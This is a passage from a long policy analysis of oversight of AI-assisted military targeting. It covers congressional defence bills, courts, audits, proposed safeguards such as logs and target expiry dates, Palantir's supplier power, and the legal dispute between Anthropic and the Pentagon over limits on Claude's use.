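The staff who work on preventing civilian harm come closest to checking a target before a strike. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes how they help commanders confirm that targets are military, compile lists of places not to strike and suggest smaller weapons. A 2019 law directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and Congress later wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into statute. Hegseth therefore could not abolish the centre on his own, but NPR reports that he cut the civilian-harm teams by 90 percent. Some commands now pay for analysts out of their own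 budgets to do work that the Pentagon used to organise centrally. Even at full strength, these teams could only advise commanders.

### What can Congress compel?

Congress can pass laws, withhold money and issue subpoenas. Its latest defence act, for 2026, includes a few relevant provisions. One, Toh reports, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, why, and for how long. This helps Congress oversee autonomous weapons, but Congress will probably learn little about MSS from it, because a system that doesn't need the directive's senior review doesn't need a waiver either.

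The act also requires intelligence agencies to track their AI's performance, including whether it is effective, safe and lawful. This is the provision most relevant to false warnings of attack. If agencies recorded every warning, missed attack and false alarm, congressional staff could work out how far to trust the next warning. But agencies could measure "efficacy" by whether analysts like the software rather than by its false-alarm rate. Toh calls the provision "threadbare" compared with guidance from the Biden administration and worries that agencies will treat it as a box-checking exercise.

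Another provision addresses disconnected databases by setting up a working group on data ontology, or shared definitions. The group's aims include making data easier to combine and share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Better links between databases might have brought the 2019 note about the Minab school to the people developing targets. They can also spread a wrong entry to more users, so the group should consider who can correct a record as well as who can read it.

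The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force. It names operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists this section in the bill the committee approved in June.

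Defence analyst Bryan Clark calls this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argues that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Software may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it weighed them. Clark's view of conventional planning is somewhat generous, since people reviewed the Minab entry several times and did not correct it.

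The Senate committee wrote its own version, which differs in what it leaves to the Pentagon.

| | House committee's text | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Orders the Pentagon to update its own policies within a year | Writes requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI into law |
| Human control | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for intervention and override | Supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safes for manual control |
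| Records | "Appropriate" requirements for auditability and traceability | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | A programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The House text explicitly covers targeting software, but the Pentagon would decide what counts as "appropriate". This discretion matters when systems are updated. The committee's summary describes requirements for "rapid revalidation", which suggests checking a system again after it changes. The bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to software, models or data, which could mean deploying them without checking them again. A neighbouring section would require Stanley's office to measure how long it takes to evaluate, approve and update AI systems, which would give officials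 a reason to shorten reviews. The bill would also let existing programmes continue while the Pentagon rewrote its policy.

Its best feature may be the reports due to Congress at least twice a year until the end of 2032, which would list the systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. If several years passed without any restrictions, lawmakers would have good reason to ask how serious the reviews were.

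The Senate requirements would be harder to evade, because the Pentagon can waive a directive but not a statute. The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed, based on the House bill and the Senate committee's version.

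Congress has had less success finding out about past strikes. In a July letter, according to Stewart and Ali, more than two dozen Democratic senators led by Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the Minab findings. They asked for an unclassified account and a plan for specific corrective actions. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. The letter did not legally oblige the administration to answer, and Republicans, who controlled the Senate, did not subpoena the findings. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which heard testimony in September about whether human approval amounts to control, cannot write laws or issue subpoenas.

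Congress has more leverage through its control of funding. A section of the 2027 House bill would withhold a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he certifies compliance with part of an earlier defence act, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy throughout both chambers' bills. Congress could similarly withhold the more than $1.5 billion that the Pentagon wants for expanding MSS until it sees the Minab report.

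None of these provisions controls the decision to strike another country first. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. If a campaign hits 1,000 targets on the first day and the president notifies Congress on the second, Congress can question the warning that prompted the attack only after those targets have been hit.

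### Auditors, courts and reporters

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. CSIS reports that in April 2025 the GAO found the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan to connect every sensor, weapon and commander, and did not track progress towards concrete goals. The armed services were duplicating one another's work and had limited awareness of lessons from past experiments. These findings are useful for judging management, but they do not show whether anyone chose the right targets. The GAO can demand records, but the Pentagon can reject its recommendations.

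The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena documents and has examined Maven, in a 2022 evaluation of how officials monitored its contracts. An inspector general with cleared staff could examine a sample of strikes in the same way. However, the law lets the secretary of defense block an investigation on national security grounds, as long as he tells Congress. The office is also vulnerable to political pressure, and Trump dismissed its head in January 2025 along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

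American courts rarely examine targeting decisions. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden, and defended the strike as a way to prevent further terrorist attacks. The owners sued, saying the intelligence was wrong. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide the case because it regarded the choice of target as a political question for the president. This suggests that victims of a strike based on a false prediction would struggle to get a hearing.

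The journalist Ahmad Zaidan, whom the SKYNET program had rated as a likely courier for al-Qaeda, also sued. A judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he could not show that a high score had put him on a list of people to kill, which only the government could have given him evidence of. Relatives of men killed by a drone strike in Yemen had lost their own case in 2017. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result but called congressional oversight "a joke".

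Reporters have discovered much of what the public knows about Minab, including the 2019 correction that never reached the target database. They cannot compel anyone to speak, and they depend on officials who may want to shift blame to software or away from it. Their access worsened in October 2025, when most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions. Records can emerge much later, as with the review of the 1983 war scare, which took a twelve-year legal effort to obtain.

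### Parliament in Britain and the court in Germany

British parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish reports, to which the government normally replies within two months. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the government to define autonomous weapons, keep humans in control of them, and give Parliament enough information to hold ministers to account. But the government did not have to accept these recommendations, and British law does not require a vote in Parliament before a war. Scrutiny would be most useful now, while engineers are still building the Digital Targeting Web and could easily add records and limits.

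In a policing case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set unusually detailed limits on data analysis. Police in the state of Hesse use hessenDATA, a Palantir system that links their databases. On 16 February 2023 the court ruled that the laws permitting automated analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because they let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes without requiring evidence of a specific enough danger. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

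The court reasoned that linking records can intrude on people's rights even if the police collected each record lawfully. A burglary victim's address, a witness's phone number and a list of car journeys may reveal something new when software joins them. The severity of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on how the software uses it. Recordings from inside a home are more sensitive than a vehicle register. An open-ended search for suspicious patterns, or a score for how dangerous someone is, intrudes more than looking up a suspect's name.

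A more serious intrusion needs a stronger justification. For the most intrusive analysis, the police need facts that point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. Legislators can allow weaker grounds if they restrict the data or the methods. They also have to set the essential limits in law instead of leaving them to the police.

An armed force could adopt similar grades. It might let analysts freely match drone video to a map of missile launchers, but let them search a whole population's phone records only with evidence of a specific planned attack. It could forbid them to use a score from such a search as the main reason for killing someone. A system like Israel's Lavender would face the strictest conditions.

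The ruling does not transfer directly to war, however. Police may generally kill only to stop an immediate danger, but soldiers attacking enemy forces face no such limit. Requiring evidence of a specific danger would therefore forbid many lawful attacks. Privacy rights also don't cover much military data, because it concerns equipment such as tanks and radars. Finally, a resident of Hesse can challenge the police in court, but a family in Minab has little prospect of a hearing in the United States.

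The court's reasoning applies much better to the decision to strike first, because the law of self-defence already requires evidence about a particular attack. A government could adopt a rule that general forecasts of risk may justify more surveillance or stronger defences, but never a strike.

In 2025 the same court heard a complaint from Yemenis about American drone strikes that relied on Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad from serious violations of international law, but rejected the complaint because the conditions for that duty were not met. A government that hosts or supplies part of a targeting network could face legal limits, though only in fairly extreme cases.

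### What have governments promised one another?

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on the day of the German police ruling. More than 50 governments have since endorsed it. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, and its measures include training users to avoid automation bias, auditable methods, and senior oversight of uses with serious consequences. If the Pentagon followed it fully, MSS would already have many of the safeguards that Congress is debating.

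But the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version included a commitment to human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that commitment before other governments signed up in November 2023.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution does not bind states. The UN's longer-running talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty from those talks could leave out software that recommends targets to a person.

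The United States and China have made narrower commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. After Trump met Xi in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would be a much broader commitment, but Voice of America reported that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without mentioning military decisions.

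Neither government has published a definition of involvement, a list of the decisions covered or a way to check compliance. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. The statements may still help if they lead to talks about false warnings, but neither government could safely rely on them in a crisis.

### Would the proposed reforms work?

A log of what each reviewer saw and decided would have let Central Command say whether Maven had supported the strike that killed a student in al-Qaim. Software can create such a log automatically, so the objection that logging would slow operations is weak. A stronger objection is that a stolen log could show an enemy which sensors had found its forces, but armed forces already protect records of this kind and could restrict the logs to investigators with security clearance.

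Expiry dates would require someone to recheck each target after a set time, perhaps hours for a truck and a year for a building. If 1 percent of the buildings on a list changed from military to civilian use each year, about 7 percent of the original entries would be wrong after seven years without checks. Checking 10,000 buildings once a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one analyst's working year. That seems a small expense for a department that wants to spend billions on the software.

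An expiry date works only if the new check uses evidence beyond the existing database entry. In Minab, reviewing the same entry again would not have helped. The analyst should have to examine a recent image and at least one source outside the target database. The system should also block an expired target rather than display a warning, since officials reportedly ignored warnings before the Iran campaign. Commanders could reasonably object that a block might protect a launcher that is about to fire. A named officer could be allowed to override the block in an emergency, with the reason recorded in the log.

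Independent auditors could check a random sample of target files rather than examine every strike. If 1 percent of 13,000 files contained a serious error, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one flawed file. The auditors could publish the error rate without naming any targets. They would need access to the original evidence as well as the final approval, and a budget that the people they audit could not easily cut. Auditing files after the fact would not delay any strikes, so worries about falling behind China or Russia are not a good reason to oppose audits.

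A mandatory pause is more controversial. Brian Hudson proposes one in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. He also notes that the Red Cross recommends re-testing or suspending military AI when its reliability, safety or legality is in doubt.

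Armed forces already accept pauses to protect their own people. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight American airmen, the US military grounded the whole fleet for about three months. But it was not fighting a major war at the time, and it had other aircraft to use. Commanders in a war could argue that a pause would expose their troops, and that an enemy might place weapons beside a school to trigger one.

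Pausing a platform could also leave the source of an error in place. The Minab error came from an old database, and switching off MSS might have left planners using the same database with fewer tools for checking it. It would have been better to suspend strikes on every fixed target with an equally old entry until someone had re-verified the entry. A rule could require this kind of pause while still allowing attacks on launchers that were about to fire. That would answer much of the objection about speed, because a building that has stood for ten years will usually still be there after the check.

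Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. Congress could reduce that risk by tying the restrictions to measured error rates, so that a system with a good audit record could get later expiry dates or fewer checks. The Pentagon would then have a reason to collect the evidence outsiders have been asking for.

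## What power do the suppliers have?

Auditors can study error rates and logs only if the software records them. Palantir and its partners build that software, so they influence targeting even though their employees do not approve strikes. They also gain ordinary commercial power, because leaving is expensive for a customer that has moved its data and staff onto one company's platform.

### How design shapes a decision

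A supplier's influence starts with the data model. The model might give every building a field for its military function but none for the date when someone last checked it. An analyst who knows that a check is old would then have no obvious place to record this, and nobody could search for all the buildings with old checks.

If the default ranking puts the fastest weapon first, a jet with a large bomb will appear above a slower drone with a small warhead. An officer can sort the list by expected civilian harm only if the designers included that measure. The designers also choose whether a 55 percent match and a 95 percent match get the same yellow box, and whether the log records what was on the screen or only the officer's click.

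Armed forces can change much of a platform's design. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps helped developers revise the Maven Smart System every 90 days, and the Pentagon decides which features to pay for. But the supplier usually makes the first proposal, and few users will ask for a data field they have never seen.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. They also say industry leaders are taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology they profit from. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. He may well believe this, but lighter rules would also help Palantir sell software.

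Buyers can set their own priorities through contracts. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the ministry will check every three months whether the platform is available, how quickly Palantir responds to faults, whether the platform meets each programme's requirements, and whether Palantir keeps social commitments such as creating jobs. The programme requirements may cover accuracy, but the public notice does not mention wrong labels or outdated records, and a platform that shows a school as a barracks could still meet the availability target.

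### Why is it hard to leave?

A customer begins to depend on the supplier when engineers convert its databases to the platform's data model. They have to work out, for example, that a vehicle number in one database and a serial number in another belong to the same truck. Units then build their own tools on the platform, as the US Marine Corps has done for its situation reports. Staff learn the new screens, and the customer switches off the older systems. Leaving becomes still harder when allies buy the same software. The British contract covers software that works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, so a rival product would have to do the same.

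A customer that leaves has to repeat most of this work, possibly during a war. Retraining 100,000 MSS users for two days each would take 200,000 working days, or about 900 person-years, and the customer would also have to convert its records. The existing supplier can therefore charge more than its rivals. If leaving costs £200 million and a rival would be £20 million a year cheaper, the customer needs ten years to recover the cost of switching.

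The British ministry signed a £75 million contract with Palantir in 2022, according to the Morning Star. Its new contract is worth £240.6 million over the three years to March 2029, and the ministry awarded it without a competition. Dependence on Palantir could explain this, but so could satisfaction with the software and a wish to use it more widely.

Palantir says that its customers own and control their data and can connect other companies' software. CSIS cites a Palantir demonstration in which MSS took in detections from another company's AI, and reports Palantir's claim that its platform can work with many language models. These protections are useful, but a customer that owns its records may still struggle to move the links between them, the rules on who may see them and the tools its staff have built to another supplier. An armed force could test Palantir's claim by moving one working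 part of the system to a rival product each year and recording how long it took.

### Who answers for a strike?

According to heise online, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people are responsible for selecting and authorising targets. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British business, told the BBC that accountability for how armed forces use the technology in combat was "not our role" (Gülen, 2026, *Not our role*).

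This is a fair account of who gives the orders. Palantir does not command the forces that use MSS, and its employees may not be allowed to see every target. But responsibility can be shared. An airline is responsible for its pilots, while the manufacturer is responsible for an altimeter that shows the wrong height. Similarly, a commander should answer for failing to check a building, as should the supplier if its display hid the age of the record. Critics cited by Gülen add that Maven's speed leaves little time for thorough verification. A company that sells this speed shares responsibility for the haste that results.

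TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described the company's new focus on civilian protection and linked it to the challenge Palantir would soon face in a divided Washington. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to flag errors in intelligence, which gives the pitch some substance. But the pitch fits poorly with Mosley's position. If Palantir wants credit for keeping clinics off target lists, it should also accept some blame when a defect in its software leaves one on.

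Companies also influence what buyers expect of a war. In *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (2025), Vanderborght and Nadibaidze examined promotional videos for two decision-support systems. One was TITAN, a ground system for intelligence and targeting that Palantir is building for the US Army under a contract worth about $178 million. The other was Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril that is meant to let one operator command large numbers of cheap military machines.

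The researchers found that the videos present war as clean, controllable and precise, and obscure civilian deaths, destroyed infrastructure, technical malfunctions and mistaken decisions. The companies also present their software as a moral necessity in a struggle between Western democracies and their rivals. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that this helps the companies claim authority about what future wars will be like, and so persuade governments to buy the tools for fighting them.

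Most advertisements leave out a product's failures. The study analyses the videos rather than their effect on viewers, so it does not show that watching one made a general or a minister readier to attack. Such an effect would matter for pre-emption, because leaders who underestimate the harm from a mistaken strike will need less evidence before they order an attack. Researchers could test for it by showing officers the same demonstration with and without a misidentified target, then asking how sure they would need to be before attacking.

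### The dispute over Claude

Palantir's suppliers include Anthropic, whose Claude models provided the language features of MSS. The two companies announced a partnership in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

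On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with the help of Claude running in a Palantir system. Press reports said Anthropic then raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

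That month Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The attack on Iran began two days later, and American forces reportedly used Claude through MSS in the war.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. President Trump also told all federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months.

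Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside the designation under the narrower law. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic.

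On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

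Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a restriction a contractor states openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but these are weak evidence unless we also know how many similar requests it refused. The exclusion under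 the broader law remains in force.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon had certified Grok for classified systems by March, but it was not a ready replacement. Michael said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily", because connecting a model to a protected network takes a lot of work. Palantir's software may accept many models in principle, but its most important customer still depended on one. A later court declaration described Grok working through MSS, so the Pentagon has apparently made progress. No public account shows whether it has finished removing Claude. Replacing Palantir would be harder, because the Pentagon would also have to replace the data model, the maps and the tools its staff have built.

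### Should a company be able to set limits?

Companies have some good reasons to restrict how armed forces use their products. Their engineers may know of weaknesses that the buyer is unaware of, and Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" is also a weak limit where lawyers disagree about the law, as they do about the attack on Iran. A supplier that had agreed to it could hardly insist on its own interpretation in the middle of a war.

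The case for leaving the decision to elected governments is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company that can forbid an unjust attack can also obstruct a justified defence, and its policy may change with its owners. Commanders also need to know that their software will work. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

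These arguments conflict less if the company sets its limits before the sale. A government that dislikes the limits can then buy something else, whereas it may have no alternative if a supplier withdraws its software during an operation. The public record does not show that Anthropic withdrew its software in this way. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract without using the label, but that would not have removed Claude from contractors' systems. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether instead of investigating how each contractor used it. The drawback is that other suppliers may now hesitate to mention a weakness in their products if doing so means refusing a use that the Pentagon wants.

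Anthropic's two prohibitions would have done little to prevent a pre-emptive attack. Officers could still use Claude to rank targets for a person to approve, or to summarise evidence that an enemy was about to strike. A company's refusal also matters less when competitors are willing to take its place, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven. Legal limits would apply to whichever company won the contract.

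### Why do some European forces want another supplier?

European governments worry that Palantir, a company they do not control, could change software that their operations depend on. The Pentagon had much the same worry about Anthropic. Palantir says that NATO's version of MSS has no kill switch, but the American judges' point about new versions applies here too, because a supplier can influence a system through its updates even if it cannot turn the system off.

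Britain has accepted this dependence more readily than most. Palantir may invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain under their 2025 partnership, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, though people often describe that figure as the value of the partnership. The partnership could bring defence work worth up to £750 million over five years, but the £240.6 million contract is a firmer guide to what the ministry has agreed to pay. The government promised that military data would remain "sovereign" and that the Digital Targeting Web would have many suppliers. Having many suppliers would do more to reduce dependence, because a country can control its data and still have only one practical way to use it.

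Other countries have made different choices. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes the German, French and Dutch plans. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* gives the German military's reason. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the Polish contract.

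| Country | Choice | Stated reason or aim |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | MSS for every military branch, for about $300 million | To support military decisions |
| Germany | A shortlist without Palantir, for use from 2027 | To keep company staff away from national data |
| France | Its own platform, Arcadia, ready for the field by mid-2027 | European autonomy |
| Netherlands | Some Palantir software now, but a European alternative within two years | Less dependence on American technology |
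| Switzerland | Repeated refusals of Palantir's offers | Army experts could not rule out a leak of data |

An investigation by the magazine Republik (2025) and the WAV research collective made the Swiss case public. It found that Swiss agencies had rejected Palantir at least nine times over seven years. The army's warning that a leak "could not be ruled out" does not mean that the experts found one, so it is narrower than some accounts suggest. The risk depends on where the software runs and who maintains it. Palantir could obtain little from software on a disconnected Swiss server that only Swiss staff could enter, but it might see a great deal if its engineers needed regular access. According to Steiner's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"*, the company has sued the magazine to make it print a counterstatement.

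Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads Germany's cyber forces, said in April 2026 that giving industry staff access to national datasets was "unthinkable" at present. A supplier could comply with this restriction by training German soldiers to run the software. The restriction would also rule out a European company whose engineers needed the same access.

Some European officials told Reuters that no European product matches Palantir's scale and operational experience. A person familiar with Germany's plans said that the shortlisted products would not equal Palantir's but could meet about 80 percent of the military's needs within a year. Whether that is enough depends on what the missing 20 percent contains. A slower logistics tool would be tolerable, but a missing link to air defence radar might not be. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told European journalists on 27 November that those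 responsible for innovation policy were either incompetent or unwilling to make hard decisions, according to Oren (2026), in *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. He may be right about the gap in quality, but his company stands to lose contracts if European governments choose other suppliers.

None of these governments cited concerns about haste or pre-emptive attack as its reason for looking elsewhere. A European platform could keep German data in Germany and still rank the fastest weapon first, hide the age of a record or present a troop movement as an imminent attack. Governments that build their own software will find it easier to inspect and change these features, but they will have to ask for that in the specification.
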